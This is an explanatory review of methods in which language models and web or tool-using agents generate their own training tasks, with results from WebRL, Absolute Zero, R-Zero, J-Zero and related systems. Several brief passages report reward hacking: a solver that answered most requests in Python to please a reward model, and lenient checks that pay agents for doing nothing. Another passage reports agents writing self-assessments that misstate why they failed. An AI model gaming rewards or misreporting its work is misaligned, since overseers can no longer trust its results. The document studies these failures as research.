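These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 they were well above the 17.6% that GPT-4-Turbo achieved with prompting alone. But Wei and colleagues report that by 2025 OpenAI's o3 solved 39.4% of the same tasks without any web training by the researchers.

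The gap of 12 percentage points between DigiRL and *WebRL* on the smallest model is about 20 tasks. *WebRL* repeated its training with four random seeds and finished above every baseline each time, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two methods differ in their update rules, value networks and types of replay buffer as well as their tasks. Two weaker baselines, which scored 23.0% and 28.5%, trained only on attempts from *WebRL*'s first phase, so they also had much less data.

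Experiments that removed parts of the method give a better idea of the causes. Without the replay buffer, the 8-billion-parameter agent got worse over time and ended at about 25%. With both replay and the KL penalty removed, it ended at 20.0%, slightly below its score after imitation training. Removing only the KL penalty or only the curriculum left final scores between 32% and 35%. Without the curriculum, the agent kept practicing the 500 instructions from the first phase, so new tasks in later phases added roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, while replay added about 18.

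DigiRL improved considerably when it trained on the growing set of tasks, but it still did worse than *WebRL*. *WebRL* without new tasks did only slightly better than ordinary DigiRL. So most of the gap between the two systems depended on both the new tasks and a training method that could use them.

Why the new tasks helped is less clear. The full system practices 4,000 instructions over eight phases, compared with 500 in the run without a curriculum, so it might benefit from the larger number and variety of tasks even if they weren't matched to the agent's ability. Separating the two explanations would require a run with 4,000 instructions written without regard to the agent's failures. The run without a curriculum also used other parts of the method, because its 500 instructions came from failed tasks and had passed the critic's filter. The wording of the generation prompt seems to matter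 little, since three versions led to final scores of 42.4%, 40.6% and 43.6%.

New tasks did not improve every skill. The agent's success rate on the map site rose at first and later fell. The team suspects that improving on the two shop sites made the agent worse on the map site. The penalty and the replay buffer were both active in this run, so they reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it.

*WebRL* also depends on outside help. People supplied the demonstrations, the checking programs that produced the judge's training labels, and the rules about impossible tasks. GPT-4o wrote the instructions, though it solved only 13.9% of the test tasks as the agent. This suggests a model can write useful practice tasks for a website without being good at using it, at least when another component filters the tasks.

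### The same websites without generated tasks

Wei and colleagues generated no new tasks. After an initial stage of imitation, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of WebArena tasks. It scored 44.8%, about level with *WebRL*. *WebRL* did better on the forum (63.2% against 47.4%) and the map (36.7% against 23.1%), but worse on the online shop (31.1% against 44.4%) and the code-hosting site (46.7% against 56.7%). Each of these differences amounts to a handful of tasks, because the evaluation had only 165 tasks across five sites.

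The two projects also scored tasks differently. WebArena's own programs checked the fixed tasks, while *WebRL* used a judge that was wrong about a fifth of the time. The fixed tasks came from the same collection as the test tasks, so they were probably good practice for the test. A small set of tasks with accurate checks could plausibly train an agent as well as a larger set with less accurate checks, but this comparison cannot measure that trade-off directly.

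Wei and colleagues also trained only on attempts by the current policy, without a replay buffer. They illustrate the reason with an agent that logs out of an account and then has to edit the user's profile. If all its training data came from an older version that never logged out, the agent could not learn that it must log in again. *WebRL* collects fresh attempts in each phase, so an agent trained this way could also learn this, though more slowly if such attempts are rare.

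In the WebAgent-R1 setup, several agents can use the same web server at once. *WEBSERV* (2025), which presents an alternative training environment, warns that these agents can interfere with each other and make training unstable. For example, one agent might change an order while another is looking for it. The second agent's attempt can then fail for reasons unrelated to its own actions, and a curriculum that builds tasks from failures would produce practice for a weakness the agent may not have.

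### Open web agents in 2026

More recent projects train on larger task collections and use models that read screenshots. *WebGym* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, on a large set of realistic web tasks, raising its success rate on *WebGym*'s own test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%. The training method is simpler than *WebRL*'s because it makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and ignores failed attempts. The scores of different runs converged after about 24,000 attempts. *OpenWebRL* trains a model half that size on live websites. Results on either task set are not comparable with the 2024 WebArena-Lite scores.

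Open models have also become better at web tasks before any such training. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured starting scores on WebArena-Verified, a corrected edition of WebArena with stricter automatic checks. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 55.6% of 27 forum tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47.8% of 46 tasks on the shop's administration pages. In 2024, *WebRL* needed eight phases of training to bring its smallest model to 63.2% and 54.3% on similar tasks. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ and the newer models are mostly larger. Still, it suggests that methods for training web agents that start with almost no successes matter less than they did, and that the harder problem is improving an agent that already succeeds about half the time.

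### Tasks from a growing guidebook

New tasks can also come from sources other than failures. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to teach an agent to use unfamiliar desktop software without human demonstrations of it. An actor model operates the mouse and keyboard, a judge model reviews what happened, and a third model writes the next set of tasks and maintains a guidebook to the software.

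At the start, the judge describes the buttons and text visible on the first screen, and the generator uses this description to write simple tasks and a first version of the guidebook. In each later phase, the actor attempts the current tasks. The judge assesses every step and describes how the screen changed. The generator then adds this information to the guidebook and writes harder tasks. For example, if the agent has learned to draw a rectangle in a presentation program, the next task might be to draw one and change its color.

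A guidebook based on observed screens also helps the generator avoid impossible tasks. *WebRL* relied on people to list what each website could not do, which would be hard to repeat for every new program. In *SEAgent*, the generator can use what earlier attempts revealed about the program. But if the judge misreads a screen, the error could enter the guidebook and lead to more bad tasks.

The judge receives the whole sequence of screens, not just the last page as in *WebRL*, and labels individual actions as correct or as steps toward failure. For a correct action, the policy samples several new actions from the same screen, and GRPO rewards those that match the type and position of the correct one. For an action labeled as a step toward failure, a separate training term with a weight of 0.2 discourages the policy from repeating it. The agent therefore gets feedback even within attempts that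 failed overall, provided that the judge identifies the right step.

Sun, Liu and colleagues started with UI-TARS, an open computer-use model, which averaged an 11.3% success rate on five professional applications from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Training one model on all five applications at once raised this to 30.6%, while training a separate specialist for each application raised it to 32.2%. They got the best result, 34.5%, by training the specialists first, teaching a single model to imitate their successful attempts, and then continuing reinforcement learning on all the software. These gains come from the whole system, including the new judge and training objective, so they do not show how much the choice of tasks contributed.

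Role-Agent takes a third approach and retrieves past tasks with similar failure modes. An agent that repeatedly chooses the wrong date range, for example, could practice on other tasks where it made that kind of mistake. A retrieved task can keep its existing check, so retrieval may avoid some of the trouble with judging new tasks. However, it can only use tasks already in the collection, and it depends on correctly diagnosing why the agent failed.

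### Repairing a failure and learning from it

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues examined that kind of diagnosis in October 2026. Their agents did not update the model's weights and changed only the text or procedures supplied to it. The study covered three ways of doing this: a memory of lessons, a written skill document, and a collection of guidance that software retrieves before each task. It used 10 models and four environments (household tasks in a text simulation, customer service with tools, online shopping and WebArena-Verified).

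The researchers deliberately made learning difficult. For each model, they selected tasks that it had failed in three separate attempts. The agent started with no stored experience, worked through these tasks in order, and could update its notes only after a failure. It never saw the verifier's verdict, the correct answer or an expert solution. The researchers measured source-task recovery, the share of failed tasks that the agent solved on one retry immediately after updating its notes, and held-out performance, its success on a separate set of tasks with the notes frozen.

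On WebArena-Verified, agents recovered between 3.5% and 15.4% of the failed tasks, but most did no better on unseen tasks than at the start. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered 11.1% of its forum tasks, while its success rate on unseen ones fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B's success rate fell from 25.9% to 7.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at 47.8% on the shop's administration pages. A much longer run with 800 household tasks also produced no sustained improvement on unseen tasks.

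Gains on new tasks were limited across most combinations of model, environment and method, but there were exceptions. In the online shopping environment, Qwen3.5-27B's average score on new tasks rose from 21.6% to 32.2% with the skill document. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model from OpenAI, fell from 31.1% to 23.8% with the retrieved guidance. The overall pattern is stronger evidence than individual results, which can be noisy because the forum test has only 27 tasks and each agent attempts them once. The drop for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B amounts to two tasks.

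Even the recovery rates may overstate how much the agents learned. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will fail it four times in a row in about 66% of cases, and its next attempt will still have a 10% chance of success even if it has learned nothing. Some of the recovered tasks were probably just lucky retries.

Human reviewers checked the agents' lessons and found that in 25% to 53% of them, depending on the model and environment, the agent blamed the failure on something irrelevant or missed its real cause. In one household task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps searching drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In its lesson, the agent praised the systematic search and recommended finishing one type of container before starting another.

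In five combinations of model, method and environment, the researchers kept only the lessons that people had verified. This modestly improved the recovery of failed tasks in all five, but in four of them, success on new tasks was no higher than with no stored experience. The verified lessons tended to be tied to the details of the original task.

On all four WebArena-Verified sites, Qwen3.5-27B did best on new tasks when its memory came only from tasks it had solved in three preliminary attempts. Showing the agent the verifier's feedback on its failures, or letting it return to the environment to investigate them, helped less. Reliably solved tasks are useless for GRPO, but they can still serve as examples of a complete procedure in a written memory.

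These results do not directly contradict the gains from *WebRL*, which updates the model's weights and improved performance on test tasks it was not trained on. *WebRL* also uses a failed instruction mainly to decide what to practice next, and the agent then learns from new attempts that are judged as successes or failures. Its replay buffer contains only successes. Adding failed attempts to the buffer made the agent improve more slowly and less steadily, because correct actions in those attempts received a negative advantage along with the mistakes.

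## How can a model set tasks for itself and learn from solving them?

*WebRL* used GPT-4o, which was not being trained, to generate new tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao and colleagues, the model being trained writes its own programming puzzles and learns from solving them, with Python supplying the correct answers. Later systems use the same loop for mathematics questions and open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. The tasks in *Absolute Zero* and these later systems take one written answer, unlike the web tasks in the previous section, which take many steps.

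### Three tasks from one program

Every task in Absolute Zero comes from a triplet, which consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Hiding one of the three parts creates a task. Here is an invented example:

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for previous, current in zip(numbers, numbers[1:]):
        if current > previous:
            total += current
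    return total
```

The function adds up every number that is larger than the one before it. For the input [3, 5, 2, 8] it returns 13, because 5 is larger than 3 and 8 is larger than 2.

In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. It cannot run the code, so it has to trace the loop in its written reasoning. Its answer is correct if it equals 13, the output Python returned.

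In an abduction task, the solver gets the program and its output, 13, and has to find an input that produces that output. The original list works, but so does [0, 13], so the software runs the program on the solver's input and accepts the input if the program returns 13.

In an induction task, the solver has to write the program. The proposer takes an existing program and writes several new inputs and a short description, and Python computes the outputs. For this function, the pairs might be [1, 2, 3] → 5, [4, 9] → 9, [7, 1] → 0 and [2, 6, 5, 6] → 12. The solver sees the description and the first two pairs. A program that adds up everything after the first number would fit both pairs but fail on the two hidden inputs, returning 1 and 17 instead of 0 and 12.

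### One round of training

Training starts from a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged. Before any updates, the base model writes an initial stock of puzzles. Each round then goes as follows:

1. For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six earlier triplets and writes a new program and input that should differ from them. For induction, it receives one earlier program and writes inputs and a description.
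2. Python runs each new program twice. The software rejects programs that crash, return nothing, give two different results or use a banned module, such as those for random numbers and dates.
3. Every puzzle that passes goes into a buffer, where it can serve as an example in later rounds.
4. The solver attempts each new puzzle eight times, and its success rate determines the proposer's reward.
5. The solver answers a batch of puzzles of all three types, Python checks the answers, and one update trains the model on both roles.

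The admission filter in step 2 checks only that a puzzle is valid. Difficulty affects the proposer's reward, but the solver still trains on trivial puzzles, and they still enter the buffer.

The update also differs from GRPO in comparing each reward with the average for the same role and task type across the batch, rather than with other attempts at the same task. A correct answer to a puzzle that the model always solves can still have a positive advantage if the model got other puzzles of that type wrong. The update also has no KL penalty.

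### The proposer's reward

If the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its eight attempts, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An invalid puzzle earns −1, so it is worse for the proposer than a valid puzzle that is too easy or too hard.

Zhao and colleagues say that this reward favors tasks of moderate difficulty. Strictly, the formula pays most for the hardest puzzle that the solver gets right at least once, which is 0.875 for one success in eight. But a very hard puzzle usually produces no successes in eight attempts and earns nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$, the average reward works out as

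$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

The expected reward is 0.07 at a true solve rate of 1%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.50 at 50%, with a peak of 0.65 at about 26%. So the reward is highest for moderately hard puzzles, which are harder than the ones solved 50% of the time, where results vary most. The peak depends on the number of attempts per puzzle, and with 64 attempts it would move to a solve rate of about 6%.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept about 80% of their full method's gain without training the proposer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only as a solver and prompted it to write the puzzles. Its overall score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. The 1.4-point gap between the two methods comes from a single comparison, and about four more correct answers on the small AIME competition sets would account for most of the difference in mathematics. The puzzles may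 also have improved in the solver-only run, because the same model wrote them and its weights were changing.

### What the model gained

The evaluation covers three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which consists of the puzzles used in training. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Mathematics, before and after | Overall, before and after | Overall gain |
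|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

The two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models practiced only on code, but their average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Comparison models trained on human-written coding problems improved by an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Tracing programs step by step may be better practice for mathematics than writing programs to a specification.

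Zhao and colleagues emphasize that the gains grew with model size in the Coder series, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The 14-billion-parameter model also started with an overall score no higher than the 7-billion-parameter model's, and a lower score in mathematics. A larger model from the same family would normally be better, so its starting score may understate what it could already do. If so, some of its 13.2-point gain could come from learning to answer in a usable form.

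Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter Coder model scored 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparison model trained on human-made tasks, but the two started from different base models. The comparison model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 57,000 human-made examples and scored 48.6. Absolute Zero scored 46.8 from the same base model. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on 8,500 human-made mathematics problems also did slightly better than Absolute Zero, at 20.5 against 19.2. Absolute Zero had a clear advantage only when both methods started from the Coder model, where training on 22,000 human-made coding examples gave at most 44.3. Self-written puzzles were competitive with human-made tasks but not consistently better.

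### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means that the reinforcement learning used no tasks or answers from people, although the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. That earlier training seems to matter a lot, because the Coder model started behind the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics and finished slightly ahead of it.

People also decided that each puzzle would be a short Python function, defined the three task types and wrote the prompts for both roles. When Zhao and colleagues trained the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on deduction alone, it scored 43.3, so about half of its 7-point gain depended on having the other two types. Showing the proposer earlier puzzles added 3 points. Each of these design choices raised the score more than training the proposer did.

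The third ingredient is Python, which gives every valid puzzle a correct answer even if the model misunderstands the program it wrote. This guarantee covers only what a program can compute in isolation, so it would not help check whether an essay is persuasive. Training also still needs supervision, since the Llama model produced some worrying reasoning during training, which a later section covers.

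### R-Zero and majority votes

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026) uses a similar loop for mathematics questions written in ordinary language, without an executor. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although nothing has checked it.

The method makes two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them separately. In each round, the proposer trains first while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and $a$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The proposer earns

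$$r = 1 - 2\left|a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty if other questions in the batch have similar wording. The reward is highest when exactly half of the answers agree.

After five updates, the proposer stays fixed and writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the software keeps the questions where three to seven answers agree. The solver then trains on these questions for 15 updates with GRPO, earning a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

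Removing the penalty for similar questions lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8. Removing the filter on agreement instead lowered it to 47.4.

### Two rewards compared

The table below shows the reward from each formula before penalties. For Absolute Zero, the share is the solver's success rate, and for R-Zero, it is the fraction of answers that match the most common one.

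| Share of attempts | Absolute Zero: share correct | R-Zero: share in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4/8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero pays seven times as much for a task solved once in eight attempts as for one solved seven times. R-Zero pays the same in both rows. (An agreement of 1/8 means that all eight answers are different.)

Rewarding the proposer heavily for tasks that the solver rarely solves makes sense only if those rare successes are real. In Absolute Zero they probably are, because Python checks the answers, although the solver can still get an easily guessed output right by luck. In R-Zero, low agreement among the solver's answers often means that the question is ambiguous or that the most common answer is wrong, so rewarding low agreement heavily would encourage the proposer to write confusing questions.

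### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose the proposer asks how many whole numbers there are from 10 to 25, counting both ends. The correct answer is 16, but it is easy to subtract 10 from 25 and answer 15. If six of the solver's ten answers are 15, three are 16 and one is 14, the pseudo-label is 15. The agreement is 0.6, so the proposer earns 0.8 and the question passes the filter. Training then reinforces the wrong answer and discourages the right one. With an answer key, the three answers of 16 would count as successes, and training would reinforce them instead.

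Voting helps when errors are scattered, because the correct answer can then get more votes than any single wrong one. It fails when the model keeps making the same mistake, even with more votes. R-Zero also rewards the proposer for questions on which the vote is close, where the winning answer is less trustworthy than one with near-unanimous agreement.

Huang and colleagues checked how often the pseudo-labels were right by comparing them with answers from GPT-4o and Gemini. The table combines these results with the mathematics averages from the *R-Zero* project page. All figures are for Qwen3-4B-Base.

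| Training completed | Mathematics average | Pseudo-labels matching GPT-4o | Pseudo-labels matching Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.58 | | |
| 1 round | 48.06 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 rounds | 48.44 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 rounds | 49.07 | 63% | 48.8% |

The two reference models also make mistakes, and their estimates differ by 14 percentage points in the third round, so the true accuracy of the pseudo-labels is uncertain. Both sets of estimates still show a clear decline. About 84% of the improvement in mathematics came in the first round, when the pseudo-labels were most accurate. A fourth round lowered the average to 46.5, an example of the collapse discussed in a later section.

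One likely reason for the decline is that the questions became harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly according to GPT-4o, but only 47% of the third round's. The untrained base model's scores were less steady, at 48%, 52.5% and 44% on the three rounds' questions. Each set has only 200 questions, so differences of a few points may be noise.

Surprisingly, training on so many wrong labels still helped, perhaps partly because the base model was easy to improve. Training it on a human-labeled mathematics dataset produced an average score of 50.6 on the same seven benchmarks, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero. If correct labels add so little, much of the gain may come from bringing out abilities the base model already had. A later section tests this possibility.

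### One model or two?

Absolute Zero uses one model to both set and solve tasks, while R-Zero uses separate models. Huang and colleagues tested a version of R-Zero with a single shared model. Its average mathematics score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 45.6 by the third. Its pseudo-labels were less accurate than those from separate models at every stage. In the third round, they matched Gemini's answers 33% of the time, compared with 49% for separate models.

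They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. In Absolute Zero, a similar bias could make the puzzles less varied or less useful, but could not make a wrong answer count as correct, because Python determines the answer. Using one model to both set and solve tasks is therefore probably safer when the check is independent of that model.

Training the proposer also seems to matter more in R-Zero than in Absolute Zero. With an untrained proposer, R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0 in mathematics, compared with 49.9 for the full method. The gap was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 52.1 with an untrained proposer and 53.7 with the full method. The two experiments are not equivalent, because the untrained proposer in R-Zero is a frozen copy of the base model, while the one in Absolute Zero still changes as the solver learns.

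Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on their own four models. R-Zero did better in mathematics on all four, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, which is not surprising, since it trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero trained on code. Results on broader reasoning tests were mixed, with Absolute Zero ahead by 4.9 points on one model.

### Open-ended requests

Majority voting works only when answers can match exactly. Ten good replies to a request for travel advice will all be different, so there are no matching answers to count. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to score replies instead. They worked with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model already trained to follow instructions.

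In the simplest version, one model plays both roles in a zero-sum game. The solver is trained to score highly, and the proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score. Unlike Absolute Zero, which gives no reward for unsolvable tasks, this scheme can reward the proposer highly for an impossible request. The published examples illustrate this risk. After 500 updates, the proposer asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 meters using only a 12-liter scuba tank. After 1,500, it asked for a new programming language, with a compiler, in under 1,000 characters. A KL penalty discouraged meaningless strings of text, but not necessarily grammatical requests like these.

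The solver could exploit the reward model too. With one older reward model, it learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not code was helpful. Kuba and colleagues responded by adding a second score. A frozen copy of the original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, awarding points for a clear request and a useful reply. Both roles receive this score on top of their other rewards, which gives the proposer a reason to write requests that can be answered well.

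GPT-4o compared each trained model's replies with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a collection of user instructions. Ties count separately, so an unchanged model would win about 33% of the time. Self-play with the quality score won 40.6%, the zero-sum version won 40.1%, and ordinary GRPO on a human-assembled set of instructions won 40.9%. Self-play therefore did about as well as training on existing instructions, and the differences are too small to rank the three methods.

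The quality score made more difference when self-play started from the GRPO-trained model. The win rate rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the score and fell to 40.0% without it. Most of the improvement was on Vicuna, a set of conversational questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Performance got worse on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests. Kuba and colleagues attribute this decline to the proposer's orderly writing style, which is unlike what many users type.

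A fixed reward model also limits how far the solver can improve, because training can't favor the better of two replies that receive the same score. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a judge. Its proposer writes a question and a hint, and the solver answers once with the hint and once without it. The proposer is rewarded when the hint lowers the probability of the answer the solver gave without it. For example, if the typical probability of each token in that answer falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the reward is about 0.69, before penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The solver then trains to prefer the answer it gave with the hint.

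A hint can change an answer without improving it, and a confidently worded but false hint could make a correct answer look unlikely. *G-Zero* has no judge, but its theoretical guarantee still assumes that the hinted answer is usually better than the unhinted one.

### J-Zero: training the judge as well

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge but trains it alongside the proposer and the solver. The proposer gets a higher reward when the judge scores the solver's replies poorly, and the solver gets a higher reward when its replies score well. Before each round of solver training, the software selects the tasks on which the judge's scores vary most. When rewards are not just 0 or 1, this serves the same purpose as selecting tasks with intermediate pass rates.

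The judge then needs examples of better and worse replies. If it chose these examples itself, it could reinforce its own errors, so the method labels them according to how each reply was produced:

- The solver and the proposer both answer the same task, and the solver's reply counts as better because training has rewarded it for answering.
- The proposer splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined reply counts as better than the solver's direct reply.

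For each pair, the judge gives scores $J^+$ to the supposedly better reply and $J^-$ to the other. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(J^+ - J^-)$, where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability that the first reply is better. This probability is 88% for a lead of 2 points and 50% for equal scores. The update increases $J^+ - J^-$.

These labels are assumptions and can be wrong. Chu and colleagues checked them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which preferred the solver's reply over the proposer's in 88% of pairs at first and in about 66% later. It preferred the combined replies in only 21% of pairs in the first round and in fewer than half until the fourth, but later in roughly 70% to 80%. Most labels favoring the combined replies were therefore wrong early in training, probably because the solver was still bad at answering the parts.

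The experiments used base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The first column averages scores for mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. The second averages scores on three tests of open-ended writing and advice.

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
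| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two in the same experiments. A version of J-Zero with a frozen judge matched the full method for three rounds and then leveled off. This supports the idea that a fixed judge eventually limits improvement, and that updating the judge can postpone that limit.

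But updating the judge explains only part of J-Zero's lead. With a frozen judge, the method still achieved 82% of its gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. The initial judge was an off-the-shelf reward model with 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the solver, already trained on a large collection of preferences. R-Zero had no such reward model. "Zero data" is therefore an even looser description of J-Zero than of Absolute Zero. Chu and colleagues also used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training each method, which a system with no external data could not do.

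The gain on open-ended tasks was also uneven. About two-thirds of it came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 6.2 to 28.6. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the score rose only from 2.5 to 4.8. Other language models grade both benchmarks, and their scores may favor the same kinds of replies as the judge used in training. Human ratings of the same replies would show how much of the improvement is noticeable to people.

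## How does self-generated training work for agents that use tools over many steps?

Unlike a self-contained puzzle with one written answer, an agent's task depends on an environment that the task writer sees only in part. Suppose a model writes the task "exchange the steel water bottle in my last order for a glass one" for a simulated online shop. The task is feasible only if the customer's last order included a steel water bottle and the shop sells a glass one. It is checkable only if a program can recognize the right change in the shop's database. The task is also too easy to teach anything if an agent can pass by doing nothing.

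A mistake in any of these three corrupts the reward. If the order does not exist, the agent earns 0 however well it behaves. If the check accepts any change to the order, an agent that returns the bottle instead of exchanging it earns 1. If the check already passes before the agent acts, the agent earns 1 for doing nothing. The systems below handle these problems differently, and all trained open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

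### Tasks that come with their own tests

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, have the model write a small test suite for every task it invents. In the simulated shop, the process goes like this:

1. The proposer receives a customer's ID and a description of the tools, and calls the tools to look up the customer's details and orders.
2. It writes an instruction and a Python function that inspects the database to see whether an agent has carried the instruction out.
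3. It writes a working solution as a series of tool calls, plus three failure cases. For an exchange, a failure case might name the wrong replacement or charge the wrong card.
4. The software resets the database and runs all of this code. It keeps the task only if the solution passes the check and every failure case fails it. Otherwise, it returns the error message so that the proposer can revise the task.
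5. The same model then attempts the surviving tasks as the solver, and each task's own function awards 1 or 0.

Most of the tasks a model writes are unusable. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote tasks for the shop, 47.7% had a check that ran, 9.5% passed when the software also required a working solution, and 5.2% passed with the failure cases included. The model therefore wrote about 19 tasks for each one it could use. Writing them took 32 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 24 hours for the practice attempts and 3 for the training itself.

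One of the researchers read 50 attempts for each version of the filter to see which errors each requirement removes. Without example solutions, many tasks were impossible. Requiring a solution removed most of the impossible tasks but let in more false successes, because a sloppy solution can easily pass a check that accepts almost anything. Some checks passed without any action. Requiring failure cases eliminated all false successes in the sample.

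Tasks with incomplete instructions still passed validation. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't specify which order, although the check may expect a particular one. Running the code cannot expose this flaw because the proposer's solution already specifies the order.

The remaining flaw, unclear instructions, is probably less harmful here than lenient checks would be. Zhou and colleagues used rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only its successful attempts, so an unclear instruction mostly wastes attempts. A lenient check would put wrong behavior into the training data.

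### Practice on its own tasks, and copying a larger model

For the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues generated 800 tasks and 12,000 attempts. They tested the resulting agents on existing benchmark tasks in four environments. In one, agents do calculations with specialized tools. In another, they find information on synthetic web pages. The other two simulate customer service for a shop and an airline.

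The table also includes a separate distillation experiment, in which the 8-billion-parameter model still wrote the tasks but learned to copy Llama-3.1-70B's attempts at them.

| Environment | Llama-3.1-8B before training | After practice on its own tasks | After copying the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 31.8% | 43.2% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| Shop | 8.9% | 13.0% | 28.9% |
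| Airline | 2.5% | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Average | 12.0% | 23.5% | 32.2% |

The average nearly doubled without a stronger model, but web browsing accounts for 62% of the gain. The customer service agents still failed most of their tasks.

The main comparison was with PAE, the earlier method in which a model proposes tasks from its first view of the environment and also judges the attempts. PAE reached only 12.9% when the model practiced alone, 10.6 points below the new method, but 30.1% in distillation, only 2.1 points below. The gap was probably smaller in distillation because distillation copied all of the larger model's attempts, whether or not the check approved them, so wrong rewards could do no damage. Most of the benefit of the tests therefore seems to come from more accurate rewards. Better exploration may also contribute, since PAE doesn't use the tools before writing its tasks.

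In the calculation environment, online reinforcement learning got more out of the same tasks than rejection fine-tuning did, reaching 43.2%, as high as copying the 70-billion-parameter model. But online training was less stable, and a poorly tuned GRPO run fell to 0% at the end.

The number of distinct tasks mattered more than the number of attempts at each one. With 200 calculation tasks, extra attempts improved performance on those tasks but slightly lowered the test score. With 400 tasks, the test score barely moved, and it rose steadily only with 800.

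The agents seem to have learned mostly knowledge specific to each environment, such as the argument format of a hotel-booking tool, or the rule that a customer service agent must ask for an email address and zip code before opening an account. A single model trained on all four environments averaged 23.0%, no better than the four separate models. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues built a set of 800 calculation tasks from examples they wrote by hand, and training on it worked better than training on the model's own tasks.

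The proposer is not trained in these experiments, and nothing adjusts the tasks to the solver's current success rate. The failure cases rule out the most trivial tasks, but they give little information about which tasks are hard for the solver. The method produces a good practice set, but it isn't an automatic curriculum because the tasks don't adapt to the solver as it learns.

### A proposer that earns more for tool use

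In *Agent0*, Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train the proposer as well as the solver, starting both from copies of the same base model. The solver can write Python code partway through its answer, read the result and continue reasoning. Most of the tasks are still mathematics problems, so "many steps" means alternating between text and code, without a website or database that changes as the agent works.

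For each proposed task, the solver gives ten answers, and $\hat p$ is the share that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is

$$R = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_{\text{unc}}(1 - 2|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}|) + \lambda_{\text{tool}} R_{\text{tool}} - R_{\text{rep}}\big)$$

The first term rewards solver uncertainty and is the same as in R-Zero. $R_{\text{tool}}$ rises with the number of times the solver runs code, up to four runs. $R_{\text{rep}}$ penalizes repetition in proportion to the share of the batch with similar wording. A badly formatted task gets a reward of zero.

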